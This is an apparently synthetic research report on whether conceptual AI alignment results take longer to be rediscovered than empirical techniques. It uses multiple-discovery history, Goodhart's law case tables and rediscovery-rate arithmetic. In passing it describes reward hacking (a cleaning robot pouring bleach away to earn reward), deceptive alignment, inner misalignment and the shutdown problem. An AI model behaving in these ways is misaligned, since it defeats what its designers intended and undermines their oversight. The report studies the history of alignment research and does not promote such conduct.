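# Counterfactual delays of conceptual and empirical results in AI alignment

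## The question and the two accounts of progress

The counterfactual delay of a scientific result is how much later it would have arrived if its originators had not produced it. If a chemist publishes a reaction in 1950 and a rival laboratory would have found it in 1952, the delay is two years.

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave as the people who build them intend, roughly as TIME defines it. Alignment researchers produce conceptual results, such as a way of framing the problem, an account of how a system might come to deceive the people training it, or a piece of formal theory about idealised reasoners. Experiments alone cannot settle how valuable these results are. Researchers also produce empirical techniques, which are methods for training a model, measuring it or looking inside it, and they judge these mainly by running them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides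 alignment research in much the same way. The question is whether conceptual results have longer counterfactual delays than empirical techniques, and whether such a difference would show that concepts come from rare insight while techniques come from the amount of work done.

Counterfactual delays are probably longer for at least some conceptual results than for empirical ones, though the evidence is thin. A longer delay would not by itself show that the result required rare insight, because it could also mean that almost nobody was trying to find it. Conceptual alignment work has had very few people in it for much of its history.

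### Multiples, singletons and the case of relativity

Sociologists of science have mostly studied this question by counting multiples and singletons. A multiple is a discovery that two or more people or groups made independently, and a singleton is a discovery with only one known independent discoverer. The sociologist Robert Merton used both terms in the title of a 1961 paper.

A multiple is fairly direct evidence of a short delay, since with one discoverer gone the other is still there. Singletons are harder to read. Publication ends the race: someone who was a year behind reads the paper, drops the project and leaves no trace. A singleton may therefore be a result that nobody else was near, or one with several rivals who never got to print. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity are a rare case where the race went on, because biologists ignored his work for decades and several of them then found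 the laws again. (The same neglect meant that Mendel's being first changed rather little.)

Einstein's two theories of relativity show how much delays can differ, even between results by the same person. The special theory, published in 1905, deals with space, time and uniform motion. The general theory, which he completed in 1915, explains gravity as the curvature of spacetime. In 1953, Einstein wrote that the special theory was "ripe for discovery in 1905". Hendrik Lorentz had published the transformations at the centre of its mathematics in 1904. Henri Poincaré had stated a principle of relativity, described how to synchronise clocks with light signals, and expected physicists to abandon the ether, the medium they thought carried light, one day.

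Fewer people were working toward general relativity. Einstein proposed in 1907 that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and in 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann suggested that gravity is an effect of curved spacetime. David Hilbert derived the final equations at almost the same time as Einstein in late 1915, but this was not an independent discovery, because Hilbert was building on Einstein's ideas and corresponding with him. Hilbert's success is good evidence that the equations would have come at about the same time if Einstein had stopped work that autumn, but poor evidence of when they would have come without Einstein in 1907. Guesses about that date run as late as the 1970s, on the argument that a simpler approximation, without curved spacetime, could have explained most of the anomalies then known. These guesses rest more on hearsay than on any reconstruction of who was working on what.

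Even special relativity is a less clear case than Einstein's remark suggests. Poincaré and Lorentz both kept the ether and the distinction between "true" time and the "local" time of moving clocks. Lorentz later called his attachment to true time the chief cause of his failure. In 1905 others already had the transformations, but nobody else had the new understanding of space and time, and Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson estimated that someone else would have needed ten years or more to reach it. So the length of a delay depends on what one counts as the same result. This complicates estimates of delay in every field, and probably most for conceptual work, where a new way of seeing the problem is often the whole result.

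### What the two accounts predict

On the genius-insight account, progress depends on rare ideas from a few people, and more workers would not have produced those ideas much sooner. On the volume account, progress scales with the number of competent attempts, so if any one contributor were absent, someone else would soon do the same work. Either account could be false, and simple arithmetic shows how one might test them.

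If N people are working on a question and each has a small chance p of answering it in a given year, the expected wait is about 1/(Np) years. With fifty people at 1% each, the wait is two years, and removing one of them hardly changes it. Under the volume account, p is much the same for all competent people, delays are short wherever many people work on a question, and doubling the number of people halves the delays.

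Suppose instead that one person has a 20% chance per year of finding the answer and the other fifty have a 0.05% chance each. With the exceptional person, the answer takes about four and a half years on average. Without that person it takes forty years, and hiring fifty more ordinary workers only reduces that to twenty. This is roughly what the genius-insight account predicts.

A long delay can also occur because few people are working on a question, even if answering it takes no rare insight. Suppose two people of ordinary ability each have a 1% chance a year of answering it. If one is removed, the other will need a hundred years on average. A long delay is therefore weak evidence for rare insight if only two people cared about the question, but it would be strong evidence if fifty able people had been working on it. The genius-insight account would be hard to defend if unremarkable researchers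 kept reaching the same conceptual results independently, in full and within a year or two of each other.

This debate is old. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes a passage in which Merton calls it a mock battle between a "heroic theory" of discovery and a theory of its social determination, and complains that "we have been condemned to repeat the false disjunction" for lack of anything better. The arithmetic partly supports him, since p can vary between people by any amount, which makes the two accounts ends of a scale. They can also hold for different kinds of work. The claim at issue for alignment is that the genius-insight account is true of concepts and the volume account is true of techniques.

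Philosophers of science have a related debate about whether successful inquiry had to reach the results it did. *Measure for Measure*, a newsletter, presents multiples, in which several people independently make the same discovery, as a natural argument that it did. But even an inevitable result can arrive forty years late. When a critic argued that work others would have done anyway has no net effect, Paul Christiano, who wrote *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, replied that in most of science and engineering, the main effect of anything is to make things happen sooner.

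### Who holds views like these

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for theoretical alignment work, comes close to the genius-insight account. He has written that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack", meaning that four times as many highly skilled people would not finish the job in anything like a quarter of the time. He observes that each newcomer with the drive to lead sets off in a new direction. In his examples, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Christiano get no help from each other's research programmes, and adding John Wentworth speeds up neither. Assistants and good operations might double one leader's pace. Soares argues that the space of possible approaches is enormous, that people with an intuition worth following are rare and thinly spread across it, and that most people without such an intuition cannot make progress. He also offers a toy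 model, which he calls crappy, in which every leader's path works but takes thirty years. However many leaders join, the solution arrives no sooner than thirty years after the first one started.

On the genius-insight account, few people can do the work and each is alone on a path, so nobody else is about to reach a given leader's results and the delays must be long. The thirty-year model is a separate claim. It is about steps that people have to take in sequence, and it would hold just as well if leaders were plentiful and easy to replace. The evidence for the genius-insight account is slight. Soares relies on a handful of named researchers and his own failed attempts to get several leaders to work in the same direction, and he allows that someone else might succeed at that. A young field whose members disagree about what the problem is would probably look much the same.

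Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that hard scientific problems usually need compelling insights. He means ideas that listeners can recognise as the type of thing that would be a big advance if true, even if they don't yet believe them, such as the relativity of time or the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. He grants that Turing machines fit this pattern badly, since a reasonable person might have taken the construction for a complicated mess even after Turing had explained it. Ngo finds no existing alignment proposal with an insight powerful enough for the hard version of the problem. Loosely directed exploration often leads to measurable improvements in machine learning, but he thinks that in alignment it leads to proposals that are appealing mainly because their flaws are hard to spot.

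Some of Ngo's readers objected that alignment may be an engineering task like spaceflight, which people achieved by improving and combining many components. Others suspected hindsight, because an insight such as Darwin's looks clean only after years of clarification. Ngo accepts that the engineering view may be right, and expects that evidence from more advanced systems would make insights much easier to find. The argument has a more basic gap when applied to delays, because an insight can be compelling without being rare. Both of Einstein's theories pass Ngo's test, yet Einstein thought one of them was ripe for discovery.

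Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, leans towards volume, at least for technology. In a long written discussion with Yudkowsky, Soares and others, he argued that valuable things generally take a lot of work to make, and that more people are already working where the returns are larger. He thinks small ideas that have a big impact without much further work are pretty rare. Yudkowsky agreed that things often take a lot of work, but held that groups of core researchers often do not scale well past fifty people and that there are not always predecessors who could have done much of the same work. They were debating how sudden the arrival of powerful AI might be, so the exchange bears on alignment concepts only by analogy. Christiano's point about returns may even count against extending his view to conceptual alignment, because a better description of how AI could go wrong makes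 nobody rich and so attracts few people.

Christiano draws this distinction in his own work. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, that his part in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, was "mostly a case of acceleration", whereas his later theoretical work was unusual or difficult enough that it "might not happen" otherwise. This is one researcher's judgement of his own projects, and people are not always good at judging how replaceable they are. The interview also suggests an explanation that doesn't depend on genius, which is that little work had been done in the area. The Alignment Research Center then had four people working full time and had put in the equivalent of about three full-time years. Christiano called that very little for such a problem, and thought someone with a new angle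 could quite possibly succeed in three to six months where three years of work had failed.

The essay *How hard a problem is alignment* presents a more literal form of the volume account. It compares alignment with the steam engine and the Apollo programme in person-years of effort, gives a rough guess that the work is 10% to 20% done, and proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate. Such calculations make sense only if a year of one competent researcher's work is roughly interchangeable with a year of another's.

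### Why the answer matters, and what nobody has measured

Funders can pay for more alignment researchers, and AI companies hope to hand much of the research to AI systems, which could increase the number of workers far faster than hiring. If the volume account holds for both concepts and techniques, progress on both should speed up. If conceptual progress depends on an insight the added workers lack, techniques will advance faster than concepts. The field could then have many well-tested methods but little idea whether they address the failures that matter most.

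The answer also bears on what an individual researcher should work on. Someone who wants to make a difference that others would not have made has reason to look for results with long delays. But some results have long delays because little depends on them, so a long delay doesn't guarantee importance.

There appears to be no direct measurement of counterfactual delay in alignment research. A second, narrow search for one found only studies of science at large. The closest is *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), which examines 12,564 highly cited papers from 1900 to 2020 that later authors tended to cite in place of the work those papers built on. Li, Lin and Wu grouped the papers that had displaced the same predecessor, treated each group as a set of multiples, and concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. One of their cases is Alonzo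 Church and Alan Turing, who reworked Kurt Gödel's incompleteness results in different ways in 1936 and 1937.

That is some support for the volume account across science as a whole, but the method has two weaknesses. Two papers can both supersede a third and still contain quite different ideas, so a shared predecessor is a loose test of whether two people made the same discovery. The count also leaves out the time between discoveries, so two made a month apart and two made thirty years apart each add one multiple.

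## Which results are conceptual, and when two results are the same

Before looking up dates to compare the delays of conceptual results and empirical techniques, a researcher has to decide which results belong in each group and how similar two results must be for the later one to count as a rediscovery. Both choices can affect the outcome of the comparison, and the required degree of similarity can determine it.

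### Sorting results by how people check them

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith defines conceptual research by the methods people have for evaluating it, whatever skills went into it. If experiments or formal methods can check a piece of work, he counts it as something like normal science, and he includes mathematics in that category. People can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate. Defining conceptual results by the kind of thinking that produced them would spoil the comparison with empirical results, because the claim that concepts come from rare insight would then be close to true by definition.

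Carlsmith points out that his definition of conceptual research excludes Einstein's work on relativity. That work was "clearly a giant conceptual breakthrough", but physicists could check it against predictions and mathematics. Most alignment concepts do meet the definition, so arguments that use Einstein as the standard example of a rare insight have to allow for this difference when they draw conclusions about alignment.

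One reader of the essay objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual thinking all the time. The reader had found incompatible figures of about one and about ten milliseconds for how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed, and argued that one experiment had not measured what the experimenters thought it had. Carlsmith agreed that noticing this takes conceptual thought, but replied that once someone proposes the explanation, other people can plausibly test it.

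Adam Shimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, divides alignment research by what researchers do. In conceptual work, they clear up confusion about ideas such as deception and power-seeking, and look for ways to solve the problems this reveals. In applied work, they test those ideas by experiment and adapt existing fields, such as reinforcement learning, to alignment. When Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked where to put software experiments on ideas outside current machine learning, Shimi answered that the split applies to pieces of research and not to researchers, so the experiments would be applied and the rest of the work conceptual.

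The two divisions classify most work the same way but differ on some of it. Shimi classified an essay on how the human brain acquires values as applied, because it adapts neuroscience to alignment. Under Carlsmith's rule, the same essay would be conceptual if nobody could test its claims when it appeared.

Theorems are harder to classify. Shimi describes applied research as "experimental and sometimes formal", yet treats the work on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, as conceptual. Carlsmith also lists that work as conceptual, although he counts mathematics as normal science. A footnote in his essay explains that a theorem others can verify is not conceptual, but that much of the value of formal alignment work is supposed to lie in the formalisation. No proof can show that a definition captures the intuitive idea behind it. For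 example, a referee can check the proofs about logical induction, but can only argue about whether its definition of good reasoning is the right one. This report therefore treats formal theory as a separate subgroup. It is driven by theory, like a threat model, but people can compare theorems far more exactly than threat models.

Work can also become easier to check over time. Carlsmith notes that better AI systems have made it possible to test some ideas about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training for strategic reasons. Goodhart's law, the idea that optimising a measure spoils it, has also become testable. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) reports the effect across a wide range of simulated environments and uses an explanation of it to devise new training methods. If results left the conceptual group whenever someone found a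 way to test them, the group would lose many of its most successful members. Results must therefore be classified by what was possible when they were first stated. A result is conceptual if neither experiment nor proof could have settled most of its worth at that time.

### One idea at three levels of detail

Goodhart's law also shows how much it matters which results we count as the same. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. Each central bank had chosen to target the measure of money with the steadiest relationship to national income. Goodhart wrote in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that many of these relationships then broke down, and that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen.

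In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", about organisations whose rewards encourage the wrong behaviour. In 1976 the psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. In one of his cases, a school programme in Texarkana paid contractors for pupils' gains in test scores, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the test. Manheim says in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018) that Campbell and Goodhart noticed the problem independently.

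On a loose match, which requires only the same central idea, this is a very clear multiple, because three people in three disciplines published it within about a year. The idea may be older, since Campbell cited 1950s studies of Soviet factories, which made the largest nails when their target was weight and the smallest when it was the number of nails.

Under a strict match, two results must be the same in full, so the claims by Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr do not count as a multiple. Goodhart's was about statistical relationships, Campbell's about people corrupting an indicator and the process it monitors, and Kerr's about rewards. Goodhart drew a similarly fine distinction between his law and the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when the policy governing them changes. He wrote that his law contains the core of the critique but is "rather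 more general", because the authorities who set a target may also change their own behaviour to claim success.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists Goodhart's law as one source of reward hacking, where an agent scores well in a way its designer did not intend. In its example, a designer notices that an office-cleaning robot normally uses more bleach the more it cleans, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot then pours bleach down the drain. The paper credits the idea to economics, so this was not an independent discovery, although its wording is closer to a 1997 restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern than to what Goodhart said in Sydney. Under a loose matching rule, this is the same result as Goodhart's and was already forty years old, but under a strict rule, the application to an agent that optimises hard for its reward is a separate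 result and needs its own search for rivals. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) lists one candidate, a formal argument by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that an AI system can do catastrophic harm if its goal leaves out some of what people care about.

The most detailed version is a taxonomy. Scott Garrabrant had proposed informally that measures fail in at least four ways when people optimise for them, and according to MIRI's *New paper* (2018), David Manheim then helped him write this up. In Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a regulator cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M, and accepts any state of the world in which M is at least some threshold c. The four mechanisms are:

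- **Regressional.** The metric is the goal plus random error, M = G + normal(μ, σ²), so choosing high values of M also chooses high values of the error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.
- **Extremal.** The relationship changes at extreme values. In one simple model, G = M + x while M is at most a, and G = M + y above it. A wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for would behave like this.
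- **Causal.** The regulator's own action breaks the link, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades by altering them. The grades go up and nobody learns anything.
- **Adversarial.** Another agent with different goals exploits the metric. In the story that gives the "cobra effect" its name, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them.

A rival would need roughly the same four mechanisms to match this taxonomy strictly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also formalised the law but divided it differently. They asked whether optimising the measure too far is useless for the true goal (the weak law) or harmful to it (the strong law), and proved that the answer depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. In the regressional case, if G and the error are both normal with mean zero and equal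 spread, a state with a metric of 10 has an expected goal value of 5, so a higher metric still brings a better outcome on average. But if enormous errors are common enough, an extreme score may mostly reflect the error rather than the goal. The theorem and the taxonomy share an idea and much of the same setting, but neither contains the other.

Here are the three versions in the format of the later case tables. The intervals are calculated from publication dates and do not appear in any source.

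| Version | First statement | Nearest strict match | Nearest loose match | Doubts about independence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a measure for control spoils it | Goodhart, 1975 | None known | Kerr, 1975; Campbell, 1976 | Few, though older work on Soviet factories was in print | Loose: 0 to 1 year. Strict: open |
| The same, for AI agents | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | None known | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020 | Serious: same research community, earlier version in print | Loose: 4 years. Strict: open |
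| A taxonomy of four mechanisms | Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, after Garrabrant's informal version | None known | El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024 | Serious: the taxonomy had been public for six years | Loose: 6 years. Strict: open |

Even the first row is uncertain. Manheim and Garrabrant remark that Campbell arguably has precedence over Goodhart, and some versions of Campbell's law date from 1969. If those count, Campbell comes first and the interval becomes six years. They also warn that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed, because neither law had a formal statement.

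### How strict the match should be

Historians of economics have argued over whether John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936 was a multiple discovery. Merton held that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and this was a common example because the Polish economist Michał Kalecki and a group of economists in Stockholm are supposed to have reached the theory independently. The economist Don Patinkin rejected both claims of independent discovery. He argued that Kalecki and the Stockholm group were mostly working on other problems, and that where they did address a similar problem, it was not part of the "central message" of their work. He would not credit an economist for something said in passing. *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* objects that this emphasis neglects the sociology of knowledge.

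By Patinkin's test, Goodhart might not get credit for Goodhart's law, which he described as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In an interview for the book *Tickbox*, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he said that he is better known for it than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles. Patinkin's test seems too strict for estimating delays, since a remark made in passing can still give other people the idea. Li and colleagues' test, which treats papers as multiples if they displaced the same predecessor, is too lenient.

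Ideally, a match would include whatever later researchers used. If they needed only the warning that a robot may exploit its reward, a loose match would have served them nearly as well, and the short interval is relevant. If they built on the four mechanisms, only something close to a strict match would have been enough. The case tables give both matches because it is often hard to tell which of these happened. A difference between concepts and techniques is much more credible if it appears under both.

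The matching rule is also hard to apply evenly. A new training method comes with equations and usually code, so two groups that give the same loss function different names will probably find out. In formal theory, researchers can sometimes prove that two results are equivalent, as Turing did when he showed that his definition of computability picked out the same functions as Church's. No such proof is available for two essays on how a trained model might come to have the wrong goal, and if they use different vocabularies, readers may never connect them. Each essay will then look like a singleton, which raises the estimated delays of concepts.

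Vagueness can also make delay estimates too low. A sentence in an old essay may seem to anticipate a threat model when its author meant something much less specific, and readers who already know the later idea can easily find such sentences. It is unclear whether these false matches or the missed matches cause the larger error, but the missed matches are probably more worrying because nobody can judge a rival result that the search didn't find.

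### The sample and how to record it

The later sections apply these rules to ten results.

| Group | Result | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Problem framings and threat models | Instrumental convergence | Agents with very different goals have reason to take some of the same steps, such as gaining resources |
| | The shutdown problem | How to design a capable agent that lets people switch it off without trying to make them do so |
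| | Inner misalignment | A trained model may pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded |
| | Language models as simulators | A language model is better understood as producing many characters than as one agent with goals |
| Formal theory | Logical induction | A way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone proves or refutes them |
| | Updateless decision theory | An agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before learning which situation it is in |
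| Empirical techniques | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Trains a model on people's ratings of its answers |
| | Direct preference optimisation | Trains on people's choices between answers without a separate model of their preferences |
| | Sparse autoencoders | Break a network's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once, that people can try to interpret |
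| | Activation steering | Changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its internal activity while it runs |

Most of these results are easy to classify. Direct preference optimisation rests on a mathematical derivation, but it counts as empirical because researchers judge it mainly by how well the trained models perform. The classification of the simulators framing is the least certain, because people could already run experiments on language models when it appeared. It counts as conceptual because its main claim is about how to think of such models, and a single experiment is unlikely to settle that.

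All ten results are here because they are famous, and fame may well be related to delay. Ten is also far too few for statistics. A better study would pick results at random from a long list of alignment work from a fixed period, including results that nobody took up. The list would need at least two sources. Shimi observed in 2021 that machine learning conferences and journals almost never published conceptual alignment research, so their proceedings would miss most of the concepts, while a list from the Alignment Forum, a website where much of that work appears, would miss many techniques. Shimi also thought that applied work had by then "completely dwarfed" conceptual work in researchers and publications. A simple random draw would therefore yield few concepts, so it would be better to draw equal numbers of concepts and techniques.

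A second person would then write a short description of each result without names or dates, and two others would sort the descriptions without seeing each other's answers. A separate group would search for rivals, spending the same number of hours on each result and using a matching rule they had written beforehand. None of them should know which answer the study's sponsors hope for.

In the case tables, the first statement is the earliest public version with a reliable date, including a blog post or a talk, so Garrabrant's informal taxonomy counts as the first statement rather than the paper that followed it. The nearest matches are those closest to it in time. The column for doubts about independence records whether the rival cited the first statement, worked with its authors or could easily have read it. For example, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) is closely related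 to El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem but cites them, so it is evidence of influence and only weak evidence of how long a rediscovery would have taken. The interval runs from the first statement to each match. If a result has no match, the case is censored and the interval stays open, because a rival may still appear.

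## How to estimate a counterfactual delay

Nobody can observe the world in which a result's originators did something else, so every estimate of a delay is indirect. The case tables rely mostly on how soon a rival appeared. A researcher can also check how much of the groundwork already existed, ask the people involved, look for accidents of history that kept one community ignorant of another's work, or give the problem to a language model trained only on text from before the discovery. These methods all help estimate the rediscovery rate, the chance per year that someone else would produce the result, given that nobody has yet.

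### From a rediscovery rate to a delay

If the rediscovery rate is a constant r, the chance that the result is still missing after t years is exp(−rt). The mean delay is 1/r, and the median is (ln 2)/r. At r = 0.05, or about 5% a year, the mean is 20 years and the median is 13.9. The mean is longer because about one result in twelve would take more than fifty years at this rate. The rate r is about Np from the earlier arithmetic, except that N now excludes the originators.

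New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of research on innovation, applies this arithmetic to science at large. If someone else has a 2% to 3% chance each year of publishing a given idea, the chance that nobody else will publish it within twenty years is 54% to 67%. At 10% a year, that chance is 12%. If 2% to 3% is instead the chance of being beaten to publication during a two-year project, the yearly rate is half as large, and the chance of twenty years without a rediscovery rises to between 74% and 82%.

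Real rates are unlikely to stay constant, since a field may gain people and tools. Suppose the rate starts at r and grows at g a year, so that it is r·exp(gt) after t years. Added up from the start to time t, it comes to (r/g)(exp(gt) − 1), and the odds of rediscovery are even when this sum reaches ln 2. Solving for t gives:

median delay = (1/g) ln(1 + g ln 2 / r)

With r = 0.05, growth of g = 0.3 shortens the median delay from 13.9 years to 5.5. Growth matters much less when the starting rate is high. At r = 0.5, it shortens the median only from 1.4 years to 1.2. A tenfold difference in starting rates therefore produces a tenfold difference in median delays when rates are constant, but less than a fivefold difference when they grow by 30% a year. In a fast-growing field, concepts might have only modestly longer delays than techniques even if their rediscovery rates started far lower.

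Independent discovery in science may be becoming more common. *More of the same?* (2026) searched eight fields, including machine learning, for pairs of papers that express the same idea. It found 139 pairs in 2025, 5.38 times the yearly average for 2015 to 2020. Some of the pairs may come from copying, or from authors using the same AI tools, so the increase in independent discovery could be much smaller.

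Rates can also fall, because researchers may move on to other topics after missing a discovery. If the rate starts at 0.05 and declines by 10% a year, the yearly rates never add up to more than 0.5. There is then a 61% chance that nobody ever makes the discovery, so the median delay is infinite.

Averaging rediscovery rates across different results can also understate the mean delay. Suppose half of a sample has a rediscovery rate of 0.5 per year and the other half a rate of 0.01. The average rate is 0.255, which suggests a mean delay of about four years. The true mean is 51 years, because half the results take two years on average and the other half take a hundred. A single pooled rate for "conceptual results" could easily hide a split like this.

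### Intervals to rivals, and results without one

When someone else later reaches the same result independently, the delay can be estimated as the time between the two first statements of it. This is an upper limit, because the later work is evidence that someone would have had the result by that date, but a third person might have reached it sooner if they hadn't given up on hearing of the first statement. However, the estimate is too low if the second person learned something from the first statement or published sooner because of it.

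The intervals between discoveries may also reflect how many people cared about a question. In 1619, Johannes Kepler classified the semiregular tilings of the plane, which are patterns of regular polygons that look the same at every corner. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* lists Paul Robin (1887), Duncan Sommerville (1905) and Alfredo Andreini (1907) as later discoverers. The gaps are 268, 18 and 2 years. The problem hadn't changed, so the gaps presumably shrank because more people had a use for the answer.

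Searching for rivals by hand is slow, but the results of automated searches need checking. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) represents each paper by a list of numbers that reflects the later work connected with it, and treats papers with very similar numbers as possible simultaneous discoveries. The method flagged 18,417 papers. Its developers checked 80 of the highly cited ones and found that fewer than half (34) were independent discoveries. In another 30 cases, the same authors had spread a finding over several papers, and the remaining 16 were not simultaneous discoveries.

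Many results have no known rival. Leaving out these censored cases makes delays look too short, because the results that take longest to rediscover are the most likely to have no rival when observation ends. Suppose rivals reproduced three results after 0.5, 1 and 2 years, while two others still had no rival after 3 and 4 years. Averaging only the three observed gaps gives about 1.2 years, but leaves out the evidence that the other two results went a combined seven years without being rediscovered.

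The remedy is to add up the exposure, the total time in which a rediscovery could have happened but had not yet. Here it is 0.5 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10.5 years. If the rediscovery rate r is constant and the same for all five results, the probability of these data is proportional to r³ exp(−10.5r), which is highest at r = 3/10.5, or about 0.29 a year. The estimated mean delay is therefore 10.5/3 = 3.5 years, three times the naive figure. The estimate is still very rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 17 years.

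We can learn even less about the delay of a single result that has no rival. If nobody has reproduced it in six years of exposure, a rate of 0.5 per year is hard to believe, because the chance of six years without a reproduction would be only 5%. At a rate of 0.1, the chance is 55%. A delay of a year or two is therefore unlikely, but we cannot tell from these six years alone whether the delay is ten years or a hundred.

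### Publication ends the exposure

The calculation also assumes that potential rivals kept trying for the whole 3 and 4 years. Rivals usually stop trying once a result is published, so exposure tends to end when the result becomes known, even if the researcher keeps watching for years.

If everyone capable of reproducing the two unrivalled results had read them within six months, each result would contribute only half a year of exposure. The total would fall from 10.5 years to 4.5, and the estimated mean delay from 3.5 years to 1.5. Counting all the years since publication therefore overestimates delays, although ignoring censoring underestimates them.

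Knowledge usually spreads gradually, so a better calculation would weight each year by the share of capable people who had not yet heard of the result. If 80% of them know of it after one year, the next three years add only 0.6 years of exposure. These shares would have to be guesses, because nobody records who has read what. Still, the five years after an essay that few academics read can contain far more exposure than the five years after a paper that every laboratory saw in its first week.

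A change to American patent rules offers a partial test of how strongly disclosure deters rivals. The patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted the patent, but it began to publish them after 18 months. New Things Under the Sun describes a 2020 study by Lück and colleagues, which found that the earlier disclosure reduced later applications that infringed on pending ones by 5% to 15%. This figure probably understates how much researchers avoid duplicating work when they read each other's papers, because patents are hard to search and some of the later applicants may have known of the earlier invention and tried to claim a variation on it.

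AI researchers post papers online before formal publication, which should leave other groups especially little time to make the same discovery independently. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) searched papers from ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and found far fewer simultaneous discoveries than earlier work had found in physics. It suggests that a second group now often sees the first group's preprint in time to cite it, so what would have been two parallel discoveries look like one paper building on another. If so, the low number of simultaneous discoveries is poor evidence that counterfactual delays are long.

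### How complete the precursors were

Another approach is to list the ideas, data and tools that a result depends on and find out when the last of them became available. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* describes several cases in which an "unlocking idea" led more than one person to the same theorem or to similar advances. In 2005, Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım ended an almost twenty-year stalemate over the gaps between prime numbers, and in 2013 Zhang and Maynard independently made large advances building on this work. Around 2003, three people or groups independently proved the same theorem about Moufang loops, a kind of algebraic structure, all using a classification that Peter Kleidman had produced in 1987.

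If the last precursor arrived recently, other people have had little time to notice what it makes possible, and several may be about to. If every precursor has been available for decades, either the remaining step is hard or few people have been looking. A naive estimate would turn the wait into a rate, so that a result that appeared forty years after its last precursor would have a yearly rate of about 1/40.

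The history of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers, is a reason not to assume a constant rate of discovery. Bernhard Riemann outlined a proof in 1859, and two mathematicians independently completed it in 1896. If the rate had been a constant 1/37 a year, the chance of a second proof within a year of the first would have been only about 3%. More likely, the rate was low for decades and then rose sharply as mathematicians developed other tools the proof needed. A list of precursors that ended with Riemann's outline would omit those tools.

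The precursors of a result can also all exist while almost nobody is able to use them. In 1998 Tom Fowler proved a conjecture about colouring graphs (networks of points and lines) using highly technical methods that only a small, well-coordinated group knew how to apply. The conjecture itself had two independent sources in 1977, but the chance of a second proof in 1998 "must have been very remote", according to *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*.

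The worst weakness of this method is hindsight. Whoever compiles the list knows the answer and therefore which old papers to include, but a physicist in 1905 did not. For conceptual results, the last missing piece is often a decision about what matters, and a list of earlier papers would not show that it was missing. The method is therefore better for finding the earliest possible date than for estimating when someone else would have succeeded.

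### What the people involved say

Originators know which dead ends they tried, and rivals know how close they were to the same result. Both give more useful answers when asked for dates and probabilities than when asked "Would it have happened anyway?", because people tend to answer yes to that for nearly every result. If a rival gives even odds that their own group would have finished within two years, the implied rate for that group is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 a year. Rates for independent groups can be added.

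Originators and rivals may both give distorted accounts, since originators gain by seeming irreplaceable and rivals by seeming close to the result. A rival may also be less independent than the record suggests. Évariste Galois found a theorem about groups slightly before Augustin-Louis Cauchy, after whom it is named, and *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* considers it quite conceivable that Cauchy knew of Galois's result. The same paper remarks that mathematicians consider arguments about priority to be in poor taste, which would keep some near misses out of the record.

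Dated drafts, emails and code are better evidence than memories. When no such records exist, statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. Einstein's remark about special relativity and Christiano's about his work on human feedback are both examples. Christiano's higher estimate for his later theoretical work might well be right, but it flatters him. Interviews also miss people who would have taken up the problem later if it had still been unsolved, because they never worked on it.

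### Isolated communities, lost manuscripts and sudden deaths

The best evidence comes from cases in which a result existed but other capable people could not learn of it. In some cases, the barrier was geographic. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in formulas for sums of powers, were published in Japan in 1712 in a posthumous work by Takakazu Seki and in Switzerland in 1713 in a posthumous work by Jacob Bernoulli. According to *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, historians who investigated possible contact between the two mathematical cultures proposed that the discoveries were independent. The one-year gap is between publication dates, however, and the ideas must have been older. Johann Faulhaber's formula of 1631 also essentially contained the numbers.

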